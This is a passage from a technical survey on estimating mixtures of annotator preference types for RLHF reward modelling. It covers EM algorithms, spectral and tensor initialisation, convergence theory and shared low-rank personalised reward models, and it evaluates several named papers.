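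### Slate queries in RLHF

In RLHF, the items would be candidate responses to one prompt. A developer would randomly assign annotators to slates of two or three responses, ask each for their favourite, and record the shares. Unless the types are known to be equally common, some annotators should also choose among four responses. Four responses give 11 slates: six pairs, four triples and the full set. Keeping each share's standard error to at most one percentage point takes 2,500 answers per slate, or 27,500 for all 11 slates of one prompt. With ten answers per slate, the minimum for the shared sets in Community Alignment, the standard error can reach 16 percentage points.

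The results for different prompts are also hard to combine, because no slate contains responses to two prompts and so no shared pair shows which type is which. We can match the types by their weights if the weights differ and stay the same across prompts. But when the types are equally common, we can't tell from the data whether the people who prefer short answers to one prompt are the same type as those who prefer cautious answers to another.

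Like the two-type theorem for pairwise comparisons, the method depends on the assumed formula. Suppose every annotator is indifferent between two responses, and a third response is a light rewording of the second. Annotators may then split 50/25/25 on the triple and 50/50 on each pair. Two types fit these shares perfectly, with half of annotators always choosing the first response and the other half never choosing it. The conference example has the same pattern, but here all annotators have the same preferences. Asking each annotator to compare the first response with both of the others would expose the mistake. Polarised annotators would choose it both times or neither time, while indifferent ones would choose it exactly once about half the time.

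## Expectation-maximization and its starting point

Expectation-maximization (EM) looks for the scores and weights that make the observed answers most probable. It can use whatever answers people have given, from a few comparisons to a full ranking, and it works with any number of types. But EM has to start from a guess, and a bad guess can lead it to the wrong types.

### The two steps

Let L_uk be the probability of all of person u's answers if u belongs to type k, which is the product of the probabilities of u's separate comparisons or choices. The log-likelihood of the data is

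Σ_u log(Σ_k α_k L_uk).

If we knew everyone's type, we could fit an ordinary model to each type separately. Since we don't, EM alternates between estimating the memberships and refitting the types:

1. The E-step computes each person's responsibilities from the current scores and weights: q_uk = α_k L_uk / Σ_j α_j L_uj.
2. The M-step sets each weight α_k to the average of q_uk over all people, and chooses the scores θ_k that maximise Σ_u q_uk log L_uk.

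The second part of the M-step is a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce fit in which person u's answers count q_uk times. No formula gives the best scores directly, but Fang and colleagues describe an iterative update that Gormley and Murphy applied to ranking mixtures in 2008. For comparisons, with strengths w_ki = exp(θ_ki), it becomes

w_ki ← Σ_u q_uk W_ui / Σ_u q_uk Σ_j N_uij/(w_ki + w_kj),

where W_ui is the number of times item i won in person u's answers and N_uij is the number of times u compared i with j. At the solution, each item's weighted number of wins equals the number that the scores predict. For rankings, the same update runs over the successive choices, with the total strength of all items still available in place of w_ki + w_kj.

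Suppose two equally common types choose the more detailed of two answers with probability 0.8 and 0.3 on every question. Someone who chose the detailed answer once belongs to the first type with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. For someone who chose it 3 times out of 4, the probability is

0.8³ × 0.2 / (0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.3³ × 0.7) = 0.84,

and for 15 times out of 20 it is over 0.999. In the M-step, the person with 3 out of 4 adds 2.53 detailed and 0.84 short choices to the first type's totals, and 0.47 and 0.16 to the second's.

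If we don't know the two probabilities, we might start with guesses of 0.6 and 0.5 and equal weights. With unlimited people who each give four answers, one round of EM moves the guesses to 0.63 and 0.47, three rounds to 0.74 and 0.36, and five to 0.79 and 0.31. With 20 answers each, the first round gives about 0.75 and 0.35, because the responsibilities are much closer to 0 and 1.

### Why the likelihood never falls

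Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, explain this property using Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For any responsibilities that add up to one,

log Σ_k α_k L_uk ≥ Σ_k q_uk log(α_k L_uk / q_uk).

The E-step chooses the responsibilities that make the two sides equal at the current parameters. The M-step then maximises the right-hand side, summed over people. The log-likelihood cannot decrease, because this lower bound starts equal to the old log-likelihood, does not fall during the M-step, and never exceeds the new log-likelihood.

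This argument shows that EM never makes the fit worse, but EM can still miss the best fit. For example, if both types start with the same scores, everyone gets the same responsibilities. Both refits then return the single pooled model, so EM never separates the types.

### Merged types and starved types

With three or more types, EM can also merge two types and fit another twice. Suppose three equally common types answer three blocks of 20 comparisons. Types A, B and C pick the first response with probability 0.9 in blocks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and with probability 0.1 in the other blocks. EM starts with two components near type A and one halfway between B and C, which has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the three blocks.

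The answers of a typical member of type B are about 10²⁴ times as probable under the halfway component as under a copy of type A. The E-step therefore still assigns everyone from types B and C to the halfway component, and the M-step again places it halfway between them. If one copy of A were moved slightly towards B, the E-step would not reassign anyone to it. Yet the true parameters would make the answers of a typical member of B or C about a million times more probable than the current parameters do.

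*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves that bad local optima exist even with unlimited data and three or more equally common, well-separated Gaussian components. Their log-likelihood can be arbitrarily worse than that of the best solution. From a random start, the chance that EM avoids bad stopping points shrinks exponentially as the number of components grows. Running EM from several random starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood is therefore reasonable for a few types but becomes unreliable for many. Two components can be easier. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) cites earlier work that proves convergence from random starts for a mixture of two linear regressions.

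Small types are also harder to recover because the E-step multiplies each type's likelihood by its weight. If the 0.3 type from the earlier example is 5% of the population, someone who chose the short answer 3 times out of 4 belongs to it with probability 0.46. EM therefore assigns more than half of that person's answers to the majority, even when it starts from the true parameters. The small type's scores are estimated from a few people with extreme answers and small fractions of everyone else's answers. The 2018 paper *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* gives a convergence rate for Gaussian components that worsens as the weights become more unequal.

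### Soft, hard and random assignment

Hard EM replaces the responsibilities by a single best guess, so each person's answers all go to the likeliest type. This is simpler, but it makes the types look more extreme than they are when people give few answers. The table shows where hard EM settles in the example with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, if it starts from the truth and has unlimited people:

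| Answers per person | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

With four answers per person, hard EM puts everyone who chose the detailed answer three or four times into the first group. Some of these people belong to the second type and happened to choose it often, while members of the first type who chose it only twice go to the second group. Hard EM then averages the same answers it used to sort people, which exaggerates the first type's preference, and adding more people doesn't remove this bias. Soft EM doesn't have this bias, because with an unlimited number of people, an update that starts from the true parameters returns the same parameters.

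The effect on small types is worse. If the second type is 5% of the population and each person makes four comparisons, the only people hard EM assigns to that type are those who never chose the detailed answer. The type's estimated weight falls to 1.4%, and its estimated probability of choosing the detailed answer falls from 0.3 to 0.

A third option is to draw each person's type at random, with the responsibilities as probabilities, as a 2019 algorithm for Plackett–Luce mixtures does. At the true parameters this adds noise but no bias, since the people drawn for a type answer exactly as that type does. Nguyen and Zhang found that random assignment gave clearly worse estimates than soft responsibilities on synthetic data and saved little time. They suspect that the noise leads EM into bad local optima.

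### A spectral start for full rankings

Nguyen and Zhang address both the starting guess and the M-step for people who rank all n items. Their starting guess comes from spectral clustering, as in the net-win method, but on vectors that keep every pair:

1. Turn each ranking into a vector with one entry for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, equal to 1 if the item with the lower number ranks higher and 0 otherwise.
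2. Compute the singular values of the table of all m vectors. Keep the first r directions, where r is the largest number up to K for which the r-th singular value exceeds the next by at least T = √(n(m + n) log n). Run k-means on the projected vectors to form K groups.
3. In each group, find the share of people who rank i above j, and convert it to log-odds φ_ij.
4. Choose the scores, with a sum of zero, that minimise the sum of (φ_ij − (θ_i − θ_j))² over all pairs.

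Step 2 adapts the number of directions to the data, because always keeping K would add noise when the types' average vectors span fewer than K dimensions. But the printed cutoff T is high for realistic data. By a rough calculation, for two equally common types with independent standard normal scores, the direction that separates them can exceed the cutoff only with about 350 or more items. The experiments used 100 items or fewer in most cases, and Nguyen and Zhang report that EM's performance there did not seem to depend critically on the cutoff.

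In the least-squares solution to step 4, an item's score is the sum of its log-odds against all other items, divided by n. Suppose 75% of people in a group rank a above b, 60% rank b above c and 80% rank a above c. The log-odds are 1.10, 0.41 and 1.39, so the scores of a, b and c are 0.83, −0.23 and −0.60. If everyone in a group agrees on a pair, the log-odds are infinite, so a developer would need to adjust such shares slightly, for example by adding half a vote to each side.

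EM then starts from these scores. Its M-step, a weighted version of an algorithm called Luce spectral ranking, resembles the random walk that the tensor method uses to turn probabilities into scores. It splits each ranking into its n − 1 successive choices. For a given type:

1. Give every choice the responsibility of the person who made it, divided by the total strength of the items then available.
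2. Let a walker move from item i to item j at a rate proportional to the sum of these values over all choices in which j won and i was available.
3. Find the share of time the walker spends at each item in the long run. The logarithms of these shares, shifted to sum to zero, are the new scores.
4. Recompute the strengths and repeat until the scores stop changing.

Setting the derivative of the weighted log-likelihood to zero gives the condition that the walker enters and leaves each item equally often. The repeated walk converges to the scores that maximise the weighted likelihood (the paper's Theorem 3.2), so the M-step is exact. The printed algorithm takes the mixture weights as given and estimates them only once, from the final responsibilities. A developer who doesn't know the weights should update them in every round, as in the standard M-step.

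For partial rankings, Nguyen and Zhang suggest using a different clustering method to initialize EM. The E-step and M-step still work, and Theorem 3.2 still holds.

### How accurate the start is

Theorem 3.1 bounds the error of EM's starting scores. It uses the earlier model, in which K equally common types differ only on the first L of n items. K is fixed, the scores on those L items are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and all other scores are zero. The number of people, m, must be at least a constant times max{K⁴, Kn}.

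If L ≥ c₁ exp(C₁√(log n)), the root of the summed squared errors over all types and items, after centring and matching the types, is at most of order

exp(D√(log n)) · [√(K² n log n / m) + √(Kn)/exp(L^0.99)],

with probability at least 1 − O(K/n⁸) − O(K²n² exp(−L^0.99)). The constants c₁, C₁ and D are unspecified. If L is at least a constant times some fixed positive power of n, and n grows faster than log m, the second term in the bracket drops out.

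Dividing by √(Kn) gives a typical error per score of order √(K log n/m) + exp(−L^0.99), times the factor in front. The first term is the usual error from limited data, and the second comes from people assigned to the wrong type. Apart from a similar slowly growing factor, the squared distance between the types' average vectors is of order nL, while the squared noise in any one direction is of order n. The share of people assigned to the wrong type therefore falls almost exponentially in L.

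The factor exp(D√(log n)) allows for items whose scores are so extreme that almost everyone agrees on them. It grows more slowly than any power of n, but even with D = 1 it is about 8.5 for 100 items. Nguyen and Zhang attribute it to a worst-case step in the proof. The same step prevents them from covering a fixed number of distinguishing items.

### Accuracy and running time

The synthetic experiments use a case the theorem doesn't cover, where only 5 of 100 items distinguish the types. Nguyen and Zhang compared their algorithm, EM-LSR, with three earlier ones that differ in the M-step. EMM (2008) also maximises the weighted likelihood, but uses Gormley and Murphy's slower update. EM-GMM (2018) matches the weighted shares of people who prefer each item in a pair. EM-CML (2020) treats every pair in a ranking as an independent comparison. The last two maximise something other than the ranking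 likelihood, so they don't guarantee that the likelihood never falls.

All four algorithms started from the spectral estimate in these experiments, and results were averaged over 25 trials. All were quite accurate with few types. With a moderate number of types, EM-LSR was the most accurate and EMM did not finish in time. The spectral estimate was better than random scores and consistently better than a method-of-moments estimate, and EM improved on it.

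On real data, Nguyen and Zhang chose K between 2 and 10 with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and held out 20% of the rankings for testing. The table gives the average log-likelihood of a held-out ranking, where values closer to zero are better, and the running time:

| Data | EM-LSR | EM-CML | EM-GMM | EMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 items | −13.64 (12 min) | −14.00 (25 s) | −13.77 (8 min) | −13.77 (20 min) |
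| Irish election (Meath), 14 candidates | −23.65 (25 min) | −23.89 (8 min) | −23.69 (8 h) | −23.63 (19 h) |
| Movies, 25 items | −49.19 (1 h) | −50.10 (41 min) | −49.77 (7 h) | −49.19 (18 h) |
| Movies, 100 items | −325.9 (3 h) | −329.6 (8 h) | −331.5 (137 h) | timed out |
| Movies, 200 items | −787.2 (7 h) | −799.0 (23 h) | timed out | timed out |

EM-LSR is much faster than EMM at about the same accuracy. Its advantage over EM-CML grows with the number of items and, with 100 movies, is 3.8 per ranking, or about 0.04 for each of the 99 choices. For small item sets, EM-CML is fastest and loses little accuracy. In separate tests, a Bayesian method gave slightly better estimates than EM-LSR on synthetic data, especially with few rankings. It also quantified the uncertainty of its estimates, but it was orders of magnitude slower.

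The movie results need some caution because nobody had rated all the movies. An algorithm filled in the missing ratings, and the rankings come from the completed table. More generally, a model can score well on held-out likelihood, which measures prediction, without recovering the right types.

### From a good start to the true types

Nguyen and Zhang prove that the start is accurate under their model and that each M-step is exact. They do not prove that EM reaches the true types from that start, which would require the start to lie in the basin of attraction, the region from which EM converges to the truth. They leave the size of this basin for Plackett–Luce mixtures as an open question. If the basin has a fixed size for given types and L is large enough, the start will fall inside it as the number of people grows, but we can't say how many people that takes.

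Balakrishnan and colleagues give a general method for finding such a region. They first consider EM with unlimited data, where the true parameters θ* are a fixed point, and require two conditions near θ*:

- With the correct responsibilities, the function that the M-step maximises curves downwards with strength at least λ.
- With responsibilities from slightly wrong parameters θ, the slope of that function changes by at most γ‖θ − θ*‖ at the point where the M-step lands.

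If γ is smaller than λ, each round multiplies the distance to the truth by at most κ = γ/λ. A higher λ means that the answers would determine the scores more sharply if we knew the types, and a lower γ means that errors in the scores distort the responsibilities less. With limited data, the error after t rounds is at most

κᵗ × (starting error) + ε/(1 − κ),

where ε bounds the difference that limited data can make in one round. This requires ε ≤ (1 − κ) times the radius of the region. The error then shrinks quickly at first and levels off at a value that more rounds can't improve.

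Their examples have two equally common types with opposite parameters, θ* and −θ*, and require ‖θ*‖ to exceed the noise level by a large enough constant factor. For two Gaussians, EM can start anywhere within ‖θ*‖/4 of θ*, which is an eighth of the distance between the types. For two linear regressions, the proven radius is ‖θ*‖/32, a 64th of that distance, and each round at least halves the error when data are unlimited.

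For mixtures of K > 2 Gaussians, *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* (2018) proves that EM converges when each estimated centre starts within almost half the smallest distance between true centres, provided that distance is large. The starting region can't be much larger, because EM can converge to a wrong solution from a start at exactly half that distance. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2021) reduces the required separation between centres to order √(log K) for the largest possible starting region, assuming unlimited data.

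### Results for logistic choices

None of these theorems covers a Bradley–Terry mixture in which each person gives several linked comparisons. The closest results are for one choice per person, with a known feature vector for each response.

Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2024), in *The EM-algorithm and the Method of Moments in Softmax Mixture Models*, analyse K types who all choose from the same slate of n items. Each item has d features, drawn at random, and each type has a vector of weights on them. The M-step takes one gradient step on these vectors instead of maximising fully. The theorem has three main requirements:

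- The types' vectors must be at least a constant times log K apart. The requirement also grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest mixture weights, and with how unevenly the features vary.
- EM must start within c/√(d + log n) of the true vectors, with similarly accurate mixture weights.
- The number of people must be large enough relative to K, d² and d log n, with more needed if some types are rare.

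If the types are about equally common, the error then falls to order K√(d log m/m) after about log m rounds. The theorem does not specify its constants, but the starting radius shrinks as features are added. With 100 items, the radius is 0.26c for 10 features and 0.03c for 1,000, where c is one of those constants. The theorem is also meant for large slates, while RLHF annotators usually see two responses.

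Bing and colleagues prove that the method of moments can provide a starting point that meets the radius condition, but the amount of data required can grow exponentially with K. They advise caution when there are about ten or more types. Their alternative uses second moments to estimate the K-dimensional space that contains the types' vectors, then draws random starting points within it. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with K instead of d.

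Even so, the proof requires far more starts than is practical. For three types whose vectors have length one, a target accuracy of 0.25 and a 95% chance of success, the proof's formula gives 227 draws if its constant is 1. EM would have to start from every set of three draws, which means about 1.9 million starts, and this assumes the mixture weights are known. In their simulations, Bing and colleagues used ten random starts in the estimated space and kept the result with the highest likelihood.

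*Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) studies two logistic types with opposite weights β and −β on the features x of a question. The probability that the first type answers is σ(w·x), so it also depends on the question. The paper proves that a round of EM is equivalent to a step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures distance by KL divergence. EM converges at a geometric rate if it starts in a region around the truth where the loss is strongly convex relative to that distance. Such a region exists when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

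Convergence does not settle what the recovered vectors mean in this model. The probability of a positive answer is

σ(w·x)σ(β·x) + (1 − σ(w·x))(1 − σ(β·x)),

which stays the same if w and β trade places. EM can therefore converge perfectly and still not show which vector describes the types' preferences and which describes who answers which questions. Linked answers from the same person could resolve this if people kept the same type across questions, but the model draws a new type for every answer.

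## From fixed items to features of prompts and responses

The theorems so far mostly assume that each item has its own score and that many people compare the same items. RLHF data rarely fit the second assumption, because most prompts and responses appear only once. For example, 10,000 comparisons can involve 20,000 responses, each compared with only one other. The graph of comparisons then splits into 10,000 disconnected pairs, and no algorithm can put the scores on a common scale. A list of scores would also be of little use for training a policy, because the policy writes responses that nobody has compared before.

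Reward models avoid both problems by computing scores from features. A language model turns prompt x and response y into a vector φ(x, y) of d numbers, usually the output of its last layer before it predicts words. In the linear version, type k has a vector β_k of d weights, and

r_k(x, y) = β_k · φ(x, y),

P_k(y beats y′) = σ(β_k · δ), where δ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

Suppose the features are length and formality, and the first response is longer and less formal than the second, with δ = (1, −0.5). A type with weights (2, 0) prefers the first response with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and a type with weights (−1, 2) prefers it with probability σ(−2) = 0.12.

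A fixed list of items is the special case where feature i equals 1 for item i and 0 for all others, so d = n. For a language model with 6 to 8 billion parameters, d is typically 4,096. Each type has about as many unknowns as it would with a fixed list of 4,000 items, but unlike with a fixed list, comparing two new responses helps to estimate them.

### Tensor methods when the input density is known

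Sedghi, Janzamin and Anandkumar adapt the tensor method to this setting in *Provable Tensor Methods for Learning Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models*. In a generalized linear model, the average answer is a function g of a weighted sum of the inputs. Here the inputs are δ and g is σ. In the mixture, each answer comes from type k with probability α_k.

Oh and Shah's method multiplies three answers by the same person. This one multiplies a single answer by a function of the features. Take one feature x with a standard normal distribution, and let f(x) be the average answer at x. Integration by parts gives

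E[x · f(x)] = E[f′(x)],

and repeating it gives E[(x³ − 3x) · f(x)] = E[f‴(x)]. We can compute the left side from data without knowing f. For d features with density p, the multiplier becomes the array S₃(δ) = −∇³p(δ)/p(δ). Differentiating σ(β_k · δ) three times brings out three copies of β_k, so

E[answer · S₃(δ)] = Σ_k α_k ρ_k β_k ⊗ β_k ⊗ β_k,

where ρ_k is the average third derivative of g at β_k · δ. The array has only K terms, and the tensor power method can find the direction of each β_k.

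The algorithm whitens with random slices of the third moment because the second moment isn't useful here. If the order of the two responses is random, δ and −δ are equally likely, so the second derivative of σ averages to zero.

This method needs only one answer per person, but exactly opposite types still cancel out, as they do in any data with one answer per person. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no type's vector be a weighted sum of the others. The method also recovers only the direction of each β_k, because a term's size depends on both α_k and the length of β_k. The paper suggests using EM to estimate these few remaining numbers.

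For independent standard normal features, the theorem needs about

d³K⁴/(ε² s_min²)

answers, up to logarithms, for an error of ε in each vector. Here s_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the β_k. With two types, d³K⁴ is 16,000 for 10 features and 1.1 trillion for 4,096. A developer could first compress the features to ten, but the compression might discard exactly what divides the types.

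Language-model features also fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. The theorem requires a known, continuous density with derivatives, but texts are discrete, and their features may cluster near a small part of the d-dimensional space. If a feature difference x can only be +1 or −1, then x³ = x, and the formula for normally distributed features, x³ − 3x, equals −2x. The apparent third moment of that feature is then just a multiple of its first. Sedghi and colleagues leave discrete inputs to future work.

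Estimating the density doesn't require annotators, because a developer can generate unlimited unlabelled pairs of responses. But the method needs third derivatives of the density, which are very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. The method also assumes that the type is independent of the features, and this assumption fails when people write their own prompts.

### A shared map with personal weights

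Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give up on separate d-dimensional vectors. They assume that everyone's reward depends on the same q features, where q is much smaller than d, and that people differ only in how they weight them:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · ψ(φ(x, y)).

The map ψ, shared by everyone, turns d numbers into q, and w_i holds person i's q weights. In the linear case, ψ multiplies φ by a matrix, and person i's full weight vector is β_i = Bw_i for a d × q matrix B.

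Hidden types are a special case: with K types, the columns of B can be the types' vectors, and each w_i has a single 1 marking the person's type and zeros elsewhere. But fitting the model doesn't reveal the types directly, because multiplying B by an invertible matrix and every w_i by its inverse leaves all rewards unchanged, much as second moments leave a rotation undetermined. The types appear instead as clusters of people with nearly the same w_i.

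The algorithm chooses ψ and all the w_i together by maximum likelihood. It then forms a set of reward functions that fit the data almost as well, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward over that set, measured relative to a reference policy. This pessimism guards against favoring responses about which the data provide little information.

For m people with ℓ comparisons each, a step in Park and colleagues' proof bounds the squared error in reward differences, averaged over people and comparisons. In the linear case, up to constants and logarithms, the bound is the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons:

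(dq + mq)/(mℓ) = (q/ℓ)(1 + d/m).

Doubling the answers per person halves this bound. Adding people shrinks only the d/m part, so it helps little once m is well above d. With d = 4,096, q = 5 and 100 answers per person, the expression is 2.1 for 100 people, 0.10 for 4,096 people and 0.052 for 100,000 people. With a separate vector for each person, it would be d/ℓ = 41 regardless of the number of people.

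The policy loss is the reward person i loses because the algorithm's policy falls short of the best one. In the linear case, the bound in Theorem 3.1 is of order

C_i √((q²/ℓ)(1 + d/m)),

again up to constants and logarithms. The coefficient C_i measures how well the compared responses cover those that the best policy would write. If annotators never saw a kind of response that person i would love, C_i can be very large. Halving the loss takes four times as many answers per person. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than order √(q/ℓ), so more people can't fully replace more answers from each. Their upper bound exceeds this limit by a factor of √q.

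These formulas are better for comparing designs than for choosing sample sizes. If rewards range from −2 to 2, the constants multiply the main term of the policy bound by more than 3,000. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact maximum of the likelihood, which is hard to guarantee for a product of unknowns like Bw_i. It requires sample covariances to be close to the true ones for every possible map, which takes about d comparisons in the linear case. Because the algorithm checks each person's fit on that person's own answers, each person seems to need about 4,000 answers.

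The bound on the error in ψ has a similar flaw. In the linear case, it levels off as people are added, unless ℓ grows too. This may partly reflect the algorithm's actual error rather than a loose bound. Like hard EM, the algorithm uses a single estimate for each person, and when each person gives few answers, the errors in those estimates can bias the shared map no matter how many people there are.

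### The diversity assumption

The average reward error doesn't depend on how people's weights vary, but the guarantee for each individual requires the weights to spread over all q dimensions. Formally, if W is the q × m matrix with columns w_i, its smallest squared singular value must be at least a constant times m/q.

For K types with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, that squared singular value is mα_min, where α_min is the smallest type's share. Every type's share must therefore be at least a fixed fraction of the average share, 1/K. If two types make up 99% and 1% of 1,000 people, one column of B may have to come almost entirely from the answers of the ten people in the smaller type.

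Without this assumption, all the estimation error could fall on one person. Park and colleagues' bound for an individual is then of order C_i √(q(d + m)/ℓ), which gets worse as people are added. Their bound on the average loss still improves, but a developer who looked only at the average could miss a minority that the model serves badly.

Adding a new person is easier because the developer keeps the learned map fixed and estimates only q weights from that person's answers. The bound has the same form as before and again assumes that the original population is diverse.

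Park and colleagues also study a version with K clusters, which assigns each person to the cluster whose reward function makes their answers most probable. The bound on the average policy loss contains a term of order (qK/ℓ)^(1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many answers per person instead of four times as many. They attribute the slower rate to their proof having to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. Another term measures how much people differ from the rest of their cluster. Adding clusters reduces this difference but leaves less data for each cluster. The theorem doesn't show that the clusters match the true types.

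Their experiment used Reddit TL;DR summaries and the five workers with the most comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons each. For Llama 3 8B, personal weights and two clusters both predicted choices better than a single reward model when the top 30% of the network's layers were also trained. Personal weights on a fully frozen network did worse, so the pretrained features seem to miss some of the differences between workers' preferences. Five people are too few to test how accuracy changes with m, or to show much about preference types.

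### When a shared basis needs less data

Counting parameters shows when sharing can help. K separate vectors have Kd free numbers. A shared basis has dq numbers in B and Kq weights, minus q² because recombining the columns changes nothing. The saving is

Kd − (dq + Kq − q²) = (K − q)(d − q),

which is positive only if q is smaller than both K and d. With d = 4,096:

| Reward functions (K) | Shared dimensions (q) | Numbers in separate vectors | Numbers with a shared basis |
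|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 5 | 2 | 20,480 | 8,198 |
| 10 | 3 | 40,960 | 12,309 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,096,000 | 25,455 |

At ten comparisons per free number, ten types need about 410,000 comparisons with separate vectors and 123,000 with three shared dimensions. In the last row, where each of 1,000 people has their own reward function, the number of comparisons needed per person falls from about 41,000 to 255.

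Sharing columns helps small types most, provided other types care about the same things. Suppose one of the ten types supplies 2% of 100,000 comparisons. Its 2,000 comparisons are too few to estimate 4,096 weights but plenty for three. But if this type cares about something no other type does, one of the three columns has to be estimated from those same 2,000 comparisons.

Two perpendicular types span two dimensions, so a shared map for them needs as many dimensions as there are types. It needs fewer when some types' vectors are weighted sums of others, as with moderates between two camps. The tensor theorems exclude this case. A developer with many related types can still learn the shared map, but has to find the types by clustering the weights or by EM.

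### Known groups and scarce minority data

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) apply the idea to groups whose members are already known. Their baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the policy to help the worst-off group. Mukherjee et al. argue that separate models waste data because groups often share some preferences, such as a liking for correct answers. In their model, group k's vector is a weighted average of the q columns of a shared matrix B, β_k = Bw_k.

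With separate models, the error for group k shrinks like √(d/N_k), where N_k is the number of comparisons from that group. If the group supplies 1% of the data, its error is ten times what the whole data set would give. Mukherjee and colleagues state that sharing replaces N_k with N, the total number of comparisons, for every group.

That can't be right in general. Suppose the majority supplies 10,000 comparisons and the minority supplies one. The minority might agree with the majority or want the opposite, and a single noisy answer can't show which. Yet the stated bound gives a small error in either case. The proof goes wrong where it treats the groups' errors as a single vector. A correct bound would need a term that depends on N_k, as Park and colleagues' bound has a term that depends on each person's own answers.

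According to a second theorem, the shared model produces better policies than separate models. The theorem's lower bound on the improvement contains the smallest reward gap over all allowed parameters. Those parameters include B = 0, which gives every response the same reward, so the smallest gap is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

The sample-complexity theorem has two parts. About d/ε² comparisons, times a factor for how well the data cover the best policy's responses, bring the policy within ε of the best. Identifying the worst-off group takes a number of comparisons that grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ multiplies it by about 16. Δ is a difference in entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over responses. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one with the highest entropy in the policy that would be best for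 that group alone, given the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref.

This conflicts with the zero-point ambiguity described earlier. Adding the same vector v to every φ(x, y) raises group k's reward by β_k · v. This can change which group is worst off, but it leaves all of these policies and their entropies the same. The 1/Δ⁴ result therefore isn't a reliable guide to how much data to collect.

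Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a majority and a minority group on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. For reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority wanted text that was mostly positive and somewhat short. For mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score from the 2026 version of their paper. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

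| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. They scored lower at 5% than at 1%, despite having more minority data, which suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the reported margins (at most 0.004 for that task).

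The gains must come from how the networks were trained, for example because the majority's data also shape the layer that the minority's scores pass through. They can't come from having fewer parameters. There were only two groups, and q was 2 for reviews and 16 for mathematics, so the shared model could represent any pair of weight vectors. With the same frozen features and exact maximum likelihood, it would give the same rewards as separate models.

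### Prototypes and new people

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns q prototypes from everyone's comparisons without requiring known groups. It describes each person as a weighted average of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In one version, each prototype is an imagined ideal response, the weighted average is the person's own ideal point, and the person prefers whichever response is closer to it. In the other, each prototype maps a prompt to a direction in feature space, and a response scores higher the better it matches the person's weighted average of those directions.

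Their theory covers the ideal-point version with a linear map and compared items drawn uniformly from a sphere. For people in the training data, the excess prediction loss on new pairs is at most of order

√((d² + qd + qm)/(mℓ)).

The d² comes from the unknown matrix that defines distances between responses. Once there are at least about d² people, the bound becomes √(q/ℓ), so each person needs a number of answers proportional to q rather than d. With 4,096 features, however, that is about 17 million people. For a new person with ℓ answers, the bound is of order √((d² + dq²)/m) + √(q/ℓ), and more answers from that person shrink only the second term.

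In practice, PAL works with far fewer people. Chen and colleagues tested it on a version of TL;DR in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. It correctly predicted 92.8% of choices for people in the training data and 91.6% for new people, after seeing ten answers from each new person. An earlier personalised method reached 91.1% for people in the training data and about 55% for new people, but it treats all new people alike, so it could not use their answers. The two types were also about as easy to separate as possible, because they had opposite preferences and differed only on length.

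Pick-a-Pic is a data set of choices between generated images. On test examples that didn't overlap with a rival model's training data, PAL predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, against 68.0% for the rival. PAL beat the rival even with a single prototype, so this gain isn't evidence of different preference types. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions to annotators had made the data too uniform. When they added artificial preferences for red or blue image filters, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

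*LoRe* (2025) also builds personal rewards from a low-rank decomposition. In the paper's experiments, the method predicted new users' choices better than the baselines and stayed effective as the number of users grew.

A model can predict preferences well even if its prototypes differ from the real preference types. Suppose there are two real types, which put weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the first of two prototypes. Moving the prototypes inward to match the types, and adjusting everyone's weights, would give the same rewards. Someone who read the original prototypes as the two groups would overstate how much the groups disagree. Finding clusters in people's weights and computing the reward function at the centre of each one is safer. Prototypes also can't represent someone whose preferences lie outside the range they span, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding new prototypes as such people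 arrive.

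## Fitting several neural reward models by EM

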